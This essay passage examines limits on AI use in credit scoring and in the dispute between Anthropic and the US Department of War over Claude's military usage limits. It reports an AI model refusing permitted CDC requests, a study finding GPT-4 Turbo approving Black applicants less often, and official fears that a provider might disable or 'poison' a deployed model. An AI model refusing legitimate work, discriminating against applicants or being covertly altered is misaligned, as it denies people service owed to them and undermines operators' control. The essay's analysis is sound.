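The entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud, with good reason. A bank may have less than a second to stop a stolen card, and a detailed explanation of why it blocked a payment would help the next thief. But a wrong fraud alert can hurt an applicant as much as a low credit score, since either can lead to a refusal. Fraud detection and credit scoring also overlap. Someone who borrows and never makes a payment may have lied on the application or lost a job the following week, and a model trained on such cases would learn to predict both fraud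 and ordinary default. A lender could call this a fraud model and avoid the high-risk duties. To show otherwise, a regulator would have to examine what the model predicts and how the lender uses it.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also sets limits by type of data, barring lenders from using special-category data or information from social networks to assess a consumer. Lenders may use data on ordinary spending if it is relevant and proportionate, so a grocery total might be allowed. Itemised receipts are riskier because some may count as special-category data under the Court of Justice's broad reading of that term.

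### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice has also had to decide who makes an automated credit decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, and it gave a general description but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

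In December 2023, in Case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces a credit score, this is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that applicants would have no remedy if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made a decision.

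The judgment closes the loophole that the US federal "principal basis" test leaves open to agencies, because its test depends on how often the recipient follows the score, which an investigator can measure from past applications. But the Court set no threshold. A lender that rejects 95% of low scorers surely draws strongly on the score, but it is much less clear whether one that rejects 60% does.

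In a later case, a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. American applicants have had a right to specific reasons for decades, though from the lender rather than the company that built the score.

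### Models that never see race

A lender might try to prevent discrimination by keeping race out of its model. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther, 2022) examines what happens when a lender does this and then adopts better technology. It uses data on more than nine million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind within three years. It compares traditional logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns. Neither model uses race in the main comparison.

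The random forest predicted default more accurately. It also lowered the estimated risk for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers but for only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated market where lenders set interest rates from these estimates, rates became more unequal, both between racial groups and within them.

The model might have done this by inferring people's race from the other inputs, or by capturing the relation between, say, income and default more precisely. Fuster and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding race to the models and seeing how much the results changed. Most of the difference came from greater precision. A lender could therefore remove every proxy for race it recognised and still see the gap widen.

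The study doesn't show that the new rates would be unfair. Lenders normally charge riskier borrowers more, and a lender could have defended the more accurate model under the old effects test. The data also cover only people who got a mortgage, so they can't show how refused applicants would have repaid.

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found a different source of inequality in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021). Credit scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their credit files held less information. In their model, making the scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the disparities in approval rates. Their result suggests that some applicants would benefit if lenders used more data about them, as the applicants in Peru benefited when a lender considered their shopping. Strict limits on which data lenders can use could keep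 those applicants from getting credit.

### Language models judging mortgages

For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

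GPT-4 Turbo approved white loan applicants about 8.5% more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. At a low credit score of 640, it approved about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants. On average, Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed gaps of varying size. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

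These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment is also limited as evidence of hidden bias because the prompt stated the applicant's race. Deleting that line would have removed the difference the researchers measured, so the result partly supports a data-based limit. But it can't show how a model would treat a real file with race deleted but a name, an address and a letter about missed payments left in. Staab and colleagues showed how much a language model can infer from text like that.

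Bowen and colleagues could measure the gap because they had assigned each applicant's race themselves. To measure it among real applicants, a lender has to find out their race.

### Testing for bias without ethnicity data

Suppose a lender's card model approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants. The lender has never recorded ethnicity, so it can't compare approval rates between ethnic groups. If 2,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the model approves 1,100 of them, their approval rate is 55%, against about 74% for everyone else. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.75, which would be a warning sign in a New York hiring audit. Dropping cigarette purchases from the model might narrow the gap and hardly affect its predictions, but the lender can't measure the gap without ethnicity data, which a limit based on data sensitivity withholds.

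US law solves this for mortgages by requiring most lenders to ask about race and report the answers, which is how Fuster and colleagues got their data. For most other loans, the regulation generally forbids lenders to ask, and the CFPB lets them use protected information they are otherwise barred from using only for a "self-test" of their own compliance. Many therefore estimate it from the applicant's surname and address with a formula based on Bayes' rule:

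P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

For example, suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives a ratio of 4 to 1, so the formula gives an 80% chance that the applicant is Black. The lender adds up these probabilities across thousands of applicants to estimate each group's approval rate.

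Lenders using this method don't have to ask applicants a sensitive question, but they create an ethnic label that the applicant never gave and can't easily correct. The labels are also systematically wrong in some cases. For example, the method tends to count a Black family in a mostly white suburb as white, and if such families are more likely to get loans than other Black families, the measured racial gap will be wrong. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use this kind of analysis after the end of the effects test. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

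Acting on the results is even riskier legally. A lender that chooses a model because it approves more Black applicants than another has taken race into account, which the CFPB objects to and the mortgage bankers fear in New Jersey. A defender of testing would answer that neither model uses race to score applicants, and that comparing them is no different from checking a medicine for side effects in women. Courts have not settled the question for lending models.

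### The AI Act's allowance and the privacy objection

In the EU, a lender needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR even to hold ethnicity data. Sex and age are not special categories, and a lender can test for bias against women or older people with data it probably has already. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides an allowance for the rest. The provider of a high-risk system may process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on several conditions:

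- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- the provider secures the data, limits their reuse and restricts access to authorised people
- no other party receives them or gains access to them
- the provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- its records explain why it needed them

The amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 were meant to open the allowance to more developers.

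The privacy objection to testing for ethnic bias is that it is safest not to collect ethnicity data at all. Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius present both sides in a 2023 article on whether the GDPR needs an exception that allows such data to be used for bias testing. Storing the data exposes people to theft and misuse whatever the reason for collecting it, and a company could use bias testing as a pretext for gathering data it wanted anyway. Europeans also have a historical reason for caution, since the German occupiers of the Netherlands used its population register, which recorded religion, to find Jews. Testing also doesn't guarantee a remedy, because a lender might collect everyone's ethnicity, discover a gap and keep the model.

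Refusing to collect sensitive data mainly protects the lender, not the applicants whom a biased model turns down, because neither those applicants nor a regulator can prove bias that nobody has measured. A one-off test on volunteers would expose far fewer people's data than storing it permanently in the customer database. However, volunteers may differ from other applicants, and the lender would need enough of them from each group to detect a gap.

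The condition against sharing in Article 10(5) also seems to rule out passing the ethnicity data to an outside body. Otherwise, an independent auditor or a public statistics office could hold the data and return only the approval rates. The lender would then never learn anyone's answer, which would meet much of the privacy objection. Under Article 10(5), the provider may have to keep the data itself, so the company with the strongest motive to reuse the data would be responsible for making sure that it doesn't.

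## Military AI and who may set the limit

In medicine and lending, legislators and regulators write most of the purpose-based limits, and companies have to follow them. In the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025), the company had written two limits into its terms, and the government, as its customer, had to follow them. The dispute was about whether a company may forbid a military to use a model for something the law allows. It had little to do with sensitive data, because the government had already cleared Anthropic for classified work.

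### A cleared model with two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the Department later gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. The order also records that the government authorised Claude in June 2025 for impact levels 4 and 5, which cover controlled unclassified information, and that in July Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million.

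Anthropic's usage policy, not those checks, determined what the Department could use Claude for. The military version of the policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits existed only as written terms, since Anthropic could neither see the Department's prompts nor switch off a model it had delivered.

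For about two years, nobody in the Department recorded these limits as a security risk.

### The "any lawful use" clause

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

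On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the customer use a model for anything the law permits and prevents the provider from adding its own limits.

Under the clause, the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the laws of war still forbid using AI for certain purposes. But the Department's lawyers usually interpret those laws first, often in secret, and the permitted uses change whenever the law does. Some of the relevant rules are Department policies, which the Secretary can rewrite.

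### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

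Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He also said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two different laws, and the Department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

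The Department based its decision on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party that might disable Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, the day after the designations, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the two laws gives the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. exclusive authority to review designations made under it.

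### The Department's case

Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how their armed forces fight, but they have no vote on who manages Anthropic. A supplier that forbids a lawful use substitutes its own judgment for that of elected officials, who have either approved the use or chosen not to forbid it. The problem would grow if suppliers set different limits, because a commander's options would then depend on which model the Department happened to buy.

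A contractual limit can also cause trouble at a critical moment, because terms such as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance" have no agreed boundaries. If a model assigned interceptors to incoming aircraft faster than anyone could approve each shot, an officer might not know whether the contract allowed this and would have no time to ask. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but an official could understandably hear it as a veto.

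Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designations that the company did not object to that use.

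Another incident is better evidence that a provider's restrictions can hinder an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone had acted in bad faith. But an agency investigating an outbreak loses time when a model refuses a request, whatever the reason.

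In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute makes the Department's argument in response to Lin's judgment. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A legal analysis in Lawfare also found the government's concerns about vendor reliability reasonable, but concluded that the designation exceeded the law.

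This is a strong case for buying from another vendor, but a weaker one for punishing Anthropic, since Hegseth himself had said the Department had many other vendors to choose from.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Language models sometimes make mistakes that their developers did not intend or predict, and a mistaken strike cannot be undone. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how these models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Department's operational expertise. Reed and colleagues similarly observe that developers know a model's failure modes better than its users do.

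Manufacturers routinely set limits of this kind. An aircraft maker specifies a maximum load without being accused of taking over military decisions. But a pilot in an emergency can exceed the load and accept the risk, whereas Anthropic's terms made the forbidden use a breach of contract. A limit based on reliability should also end once the model is reliable enough, and under those terms Anthropic would have decided when that was.

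The limit on surveillance depended less on reliability. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main argument was that surveillance law was not written for AI. Legislators assumed that watching everyone would take more analysts than any government could hire, so they saw less need to forbid it. If a model can do the analysts' work, such surveillance can remain lawful simply because nobody had thought it possible.

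The argument that elected officials should set the limit is strongest here, because Congress can update the law and Anthropic cannot. Anthropic's best reply is that it was declining to sell one service, not making law, and that the government could still buy that service elsewhere and Congress could still act. This is a convincing defence of a company's right to refuse, but it gives the customer no reason to accept the terms.

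The two sides may have been closer on the uses themselves than their public statements suggested. Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military said humans made the final decisions there too. If the Department wanted neither use, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it little in practice, and Anthropic would have lost little by trusting the Department, but neither was willing to let the other set the limit.

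### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. Google followed in April 2026, according to the technology news site The Information, which described some of the terms.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General permission** | Uses that the policy allows | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
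| **Autonomous weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control | Not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| **Surveillance** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |

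OpenAI tied its limits to existing law. Its weapons clause therefore restricts the Department only as far as the Department already restricts itself, and the Department's policy does not require a human to approve every strike. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later Secretary could not loosen the limit by rewriting the policy. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have a protection that a bare "any lawful use" clause does not provide.

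The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause required the Department to follow several surveillance statutes and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. Critics pointed out that those laws allow a great deal of surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

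Read literally, the new wording covers more than Anthropic's limit did, because it would protect a single American as well as a population. But it begins with a statement that the limit is consistent with applicable law, so the Department could argue that the clause forbids only what the law already forbids. It also applies only to intentional surveillance, and nobody outside the Department can easily observe an official's intention.

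Google's reported terms are weaker. The phrase "not intended for" describes an expectation more than it creates a duty. The Information reported that the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

### Surveillance with purchased data

OpenAI's addition concerns government purchases of personal data, which data-based limits handle badly. Phone apps record where their users go, and brokers sell those records to advertisers, investors and government agencies. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies have interpreted the ruling as not applying to data that anyone can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate that it bought phone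 location data covering Americans and did not think it needed a warrant to use it. Its staff had searched the American records five times in two and a half years.

Suppose an agency buys four records for one phone, each containing only a place and a time. The records place the phone at a house in the suburbs on Tuesday night, an office block on Wednesday morning, near a mosque at Friday lunchtime and on the route of a protest march on Saturday afternoon. Thousands of other phones passed each place, and no single record reveals much about anyone. Together, the house and the office are probably enough to identify the owner, and the other two records suggest the owner's religion and politics.

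When Amodei refused the Department's terms, he wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life. The Department already accepts, for its own secrets, that harmless facts can become sensitive when combined, since officials may classify compilations of unclassified facts.

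AI mainly changes the cost of profiling people. If an analyst needed two hours to profile each person, a million people would take about a thousand years of full-time work. Lermen and colleagues' AI agent cost a few dollars for each forum user it tried to identify. Identifying someone is a different task from profiling them, but at similar prices an agency could profile a million people for a few million dollars.

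A data-based limit would help prevent some surveillance. Congress could forbid agencies from buying precise location data, which the Department of Justice already considers too sensitive for American companies to sell in bulk to China. But agencies could then buy records of parking payments, gym check-ins or delivery addresses, which reveal much the same thing. A purpose-based limit on surveillance would cover all these sources, but it would need a definition of surveillance. An analyst looking for one foreign spy might run a model over the records of everyone in a city. Although the aim would be lawful foreign intelligence, the effect on the other residents would be hard to distinguish from mass surveillance.

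### The California judgment

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judgment covers Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the designation under section 3252, a procurement law. The Department conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban.

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as applying to covert acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract negotiation, and insisting on its terms does not make a vendor an adversary.

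The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Michael warned in his memorandum that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Department and its cloud providers test each new version before deployment, and that the Department decides when to install it. The government had not explained why those tests would miss a problem. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in situations the testers did not anticipate, but this is true of every vendor's models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models.

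The Department's remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came largely from the company's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance. The government said it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years without complaint. The government also said it feared that Anthropic might alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, which implied that accepting the clause would not have removed the risk.

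Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that the Department had skipped steps the law requires, such as explaining to Congress which less drastic measures it had considered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the Department remains free to choose its AI vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

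### The D.C. Circuit decision

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviewed the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend that designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

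The 2018 law is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition requires no bad motive. Katsas wrote that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he did not doubt that Anthropic had noble intentions.

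Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch, but the majority was not satisfied, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The Department could avoid this influence only by keeping an old version indefinitely, and Katsas wrote that the Department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Training a limit into a model can therefore count as manipulating it under the 2018 law, even if the company does so openly and for good reasons. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority's main worry was that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

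Ignoring motive makes some sense when assessing operational risk. If a model refuses to analyse an image during a battle, the developer's good intentions don't make the soldiers waiting for the answer any safer. But every provider shapes its models through training, and every leading one trains them to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Secretary could probably find the same kind of risk in any of them. Katsas had raised this point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The model is unpredictable", and adds that this is not unique to Anthropic.

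The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. It also held that the lack of advance notice had done Anthropic no lasting harm, because the company received the Department's materials on 19 March and responded to them, and Hegseth still refused to reconsider in June.

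On less drastic measures, the government's lawyer told the court that the Department had to act quickly and feared "new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it. The majority thought this would not be enough, because many of the Department's contractors also use Claude and checking each use would be slow and uncertain.

### Why the courts disagreed

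| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who must pose the risk** | An adversary | Any person |
| **Conduct covered** | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Manipulation as well, with or without a bad motive |
| **Main reason the Department acted** | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
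| **Notice to Anthropic** | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
| **Result** | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The first three rows show how both designations could rest on the same facts but have different outcomes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252.

The wording of the two laws does less to explain the courts' disagreement over the Department's motive. Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, which used openly punitive language and went far beyond military systems, while the D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower exclusion. But both courts considered Michael's reasoning, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether the company's speech or its contract terms prompted it. Lin's account explains more of the sequence of events, especially the email about being close to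 a deal. In the majority's favor, Amodei had been warning about AI for years, and the Department did not act against Anthropic until the company refused the clause.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and Henderson argued that the word should have a similar meaning. On this reading, the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary wrongly reports that Henderson thought Anthropic fell within the definition.) Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

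A provider can still propose purpose-based limits to the Department, but after that warning, one that insists on them risks losing the business of defence contractors as well as the contract under negotiation. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. Few smaller companies could risk such a loss.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks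 a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the designation stays in force until a court rules otherwise.

### Public rules instead of contracts

A public rule can restrict a military use of AI without giving any company a veto. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

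The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with tests under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the Department develops them and again before it fields them. Some systems are exempt from this review, including ones that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

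This approach has clear advantages over Anthropic's clause. It applies to every weapon and every vendor, so a commander's options don't depend on which company supplied the model. The reviewers can examine the weapon itself and how the military plans to use it, which a provider usually cannot do. They can also approve a defensive system and reject an offensive one that runs on the same model.

But the directive is the Department's own policy, so a Secretary can change it without asking Congress, and nobody outside the government enforces it. It also applies to weapons, so it may not cover a language model that only ranks targets for an officer to approve. An officer who approves dozens of targets in an hour may exercise no more real judgment than a clerk who signs every loan refusal within seconds.

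Congress could make the limits harder to change. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would forbid the Department from using AI to kill without human authorisation, carry out mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions closely resemble the limits Anthropic lost its contract over. If Congress enacted them, they would satisfy the Department's argument about elected authority and change what counts as a lawful use under its contracts.

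An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would restrict the data instead, by stopping agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a warrant or other court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. The bill would be easier to enforce than a ban on mass surveillance, because auditors could look for invoices instead of having to reconstruct what analysts did with the data. It would not prevent surveillance with records that the government already holds or can collect without a court order.

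National rules do not bind other countries, and a military that expects its rivals to use autonomous weapons has a reason to loosen its own rules. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in November 2026 they decided to draft international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted making such rules legally binding. The talks work by consensus, so either could block a text it disliked.

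## What providers can see of their customers' purposes

A ban on mass surveillance, whether written by Congress or a company, does little if nobody can detect violations. A government can send inspectors and demand records, but a provider mostly has to rely on the text that passes through its model, and in some arrangements it can't see even that.

### Visibility by channel

Customers can reach a model through at least six channels. The most familiar is the provider's consumer app. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts to the provider's computers and receive answers. The provider normally logs this traffic for a while, but some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to store prompts or outputs after the model answers. Customers can also rent the model from a cloud host or have it installed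 on a classified network. If the provider has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

The table shows what the provider typically sees in each channel, though contracts vary.

| Channel | Prompts | Outputs | Customer identity | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own consumer app** | Yes | Yes | An account, which may show little more than an email address | Only if the user mentions it |
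| **API with logs** | Yes, until the logs expire | Yes, until the logs expire | The business with the account, but usually not its users | Only if the model carries it out or the customer reports it |
| **API with zero data retention** | Only while the model is answering | Only while the model is answering | The business with the account | Almost never |
| **Third-party cloud** | Often only the cloud host sees them | Often only the cloud host sees them | The host knows, and the provider may not | Almost never |
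| **Classified network** | None for Anthropic; OpenAI says its own classifiers check its deployment | As for prompts | The agency or its contractor | Only if the customer reports it |
| **Downloaded open weights** | None | None | Unknown, since anyone can copy the files | None |

The last column is the weakest in every row, because a provider's logs usually end before the customer makes a decision. AI agents are a partial exception. If a lender lets an agent write and send a loan refusal, the decision appears in the log. Providers that keep logs may therefore see more decisions as customers give agents more of their work.

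Identity is less certain than it looks, too. A thousand hospitals that use one software firm's product can look like one busy account.

### Claude on the Department's networks

The August 2026 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains the fullest public record of any of these channels. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the software only recorded a risk score for each prompt. It couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

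The court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Department used the model. Anthropic also did not supervise the Department's tests of each new version. It would not have known if an analyst had run Claude over the location records of a million Americans, even if the risk scores had been high.

Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector and suited the company's case, but the government did not rebut it. These facts helped Anthropic in court, but they also mean that the company couldn't have told whether the Department was respecting its two limits.

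Providers could see even less of the decision that followed an output. On 28 February a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The US military was using a targeting platform that ran Claude, and struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike. He also said that the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. That is how the platform is supposed to work, but Amodei had no way to check whether anyone had looked at this target, or for how long.

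By one account, the arrangement has since ended. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, as saying in October that the change had no operational impact.

### The questions about Venezuela

A provider that can't see how a customer uses its model can ask the customer. Anthropic seems to have done so after the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and the conversation became part of the case against the company.

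Even Claude's role in the raid is uncertain. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said the military used Claude during the operation, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an anonymous source who said the military used it in preparation.

The military used Claude through Palantir's software, and Anthropic and Palantir held regular check-ins. According to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of these meetings, and the executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Anthropic had asked whether its tools were used in the raid, and Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, said the same on a podcast. Anthropic called the inquiry routine,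 according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei went further when he met Pete Hegseth on 24 February, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). He denied that the company had raised concerns, or even brought up the topic with Palantir beyond standard operating conversations. That is hard to reconcile with the Department's version, unless a question about the raid counts as a standard conversation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California didn't resolve the matter. It noted that the government's record did not establish whether the Anthropic executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use.

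Bot Mutiny quotes Michael as writing that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". In his memorandum, he wrote that the questioning made Anthropic a greater risk, although he also wrote that Anthropic's terms clearly permitted the use. If the Department's version is right, Anthropic had to ask a contractor whether its own model had been used in a military raid.

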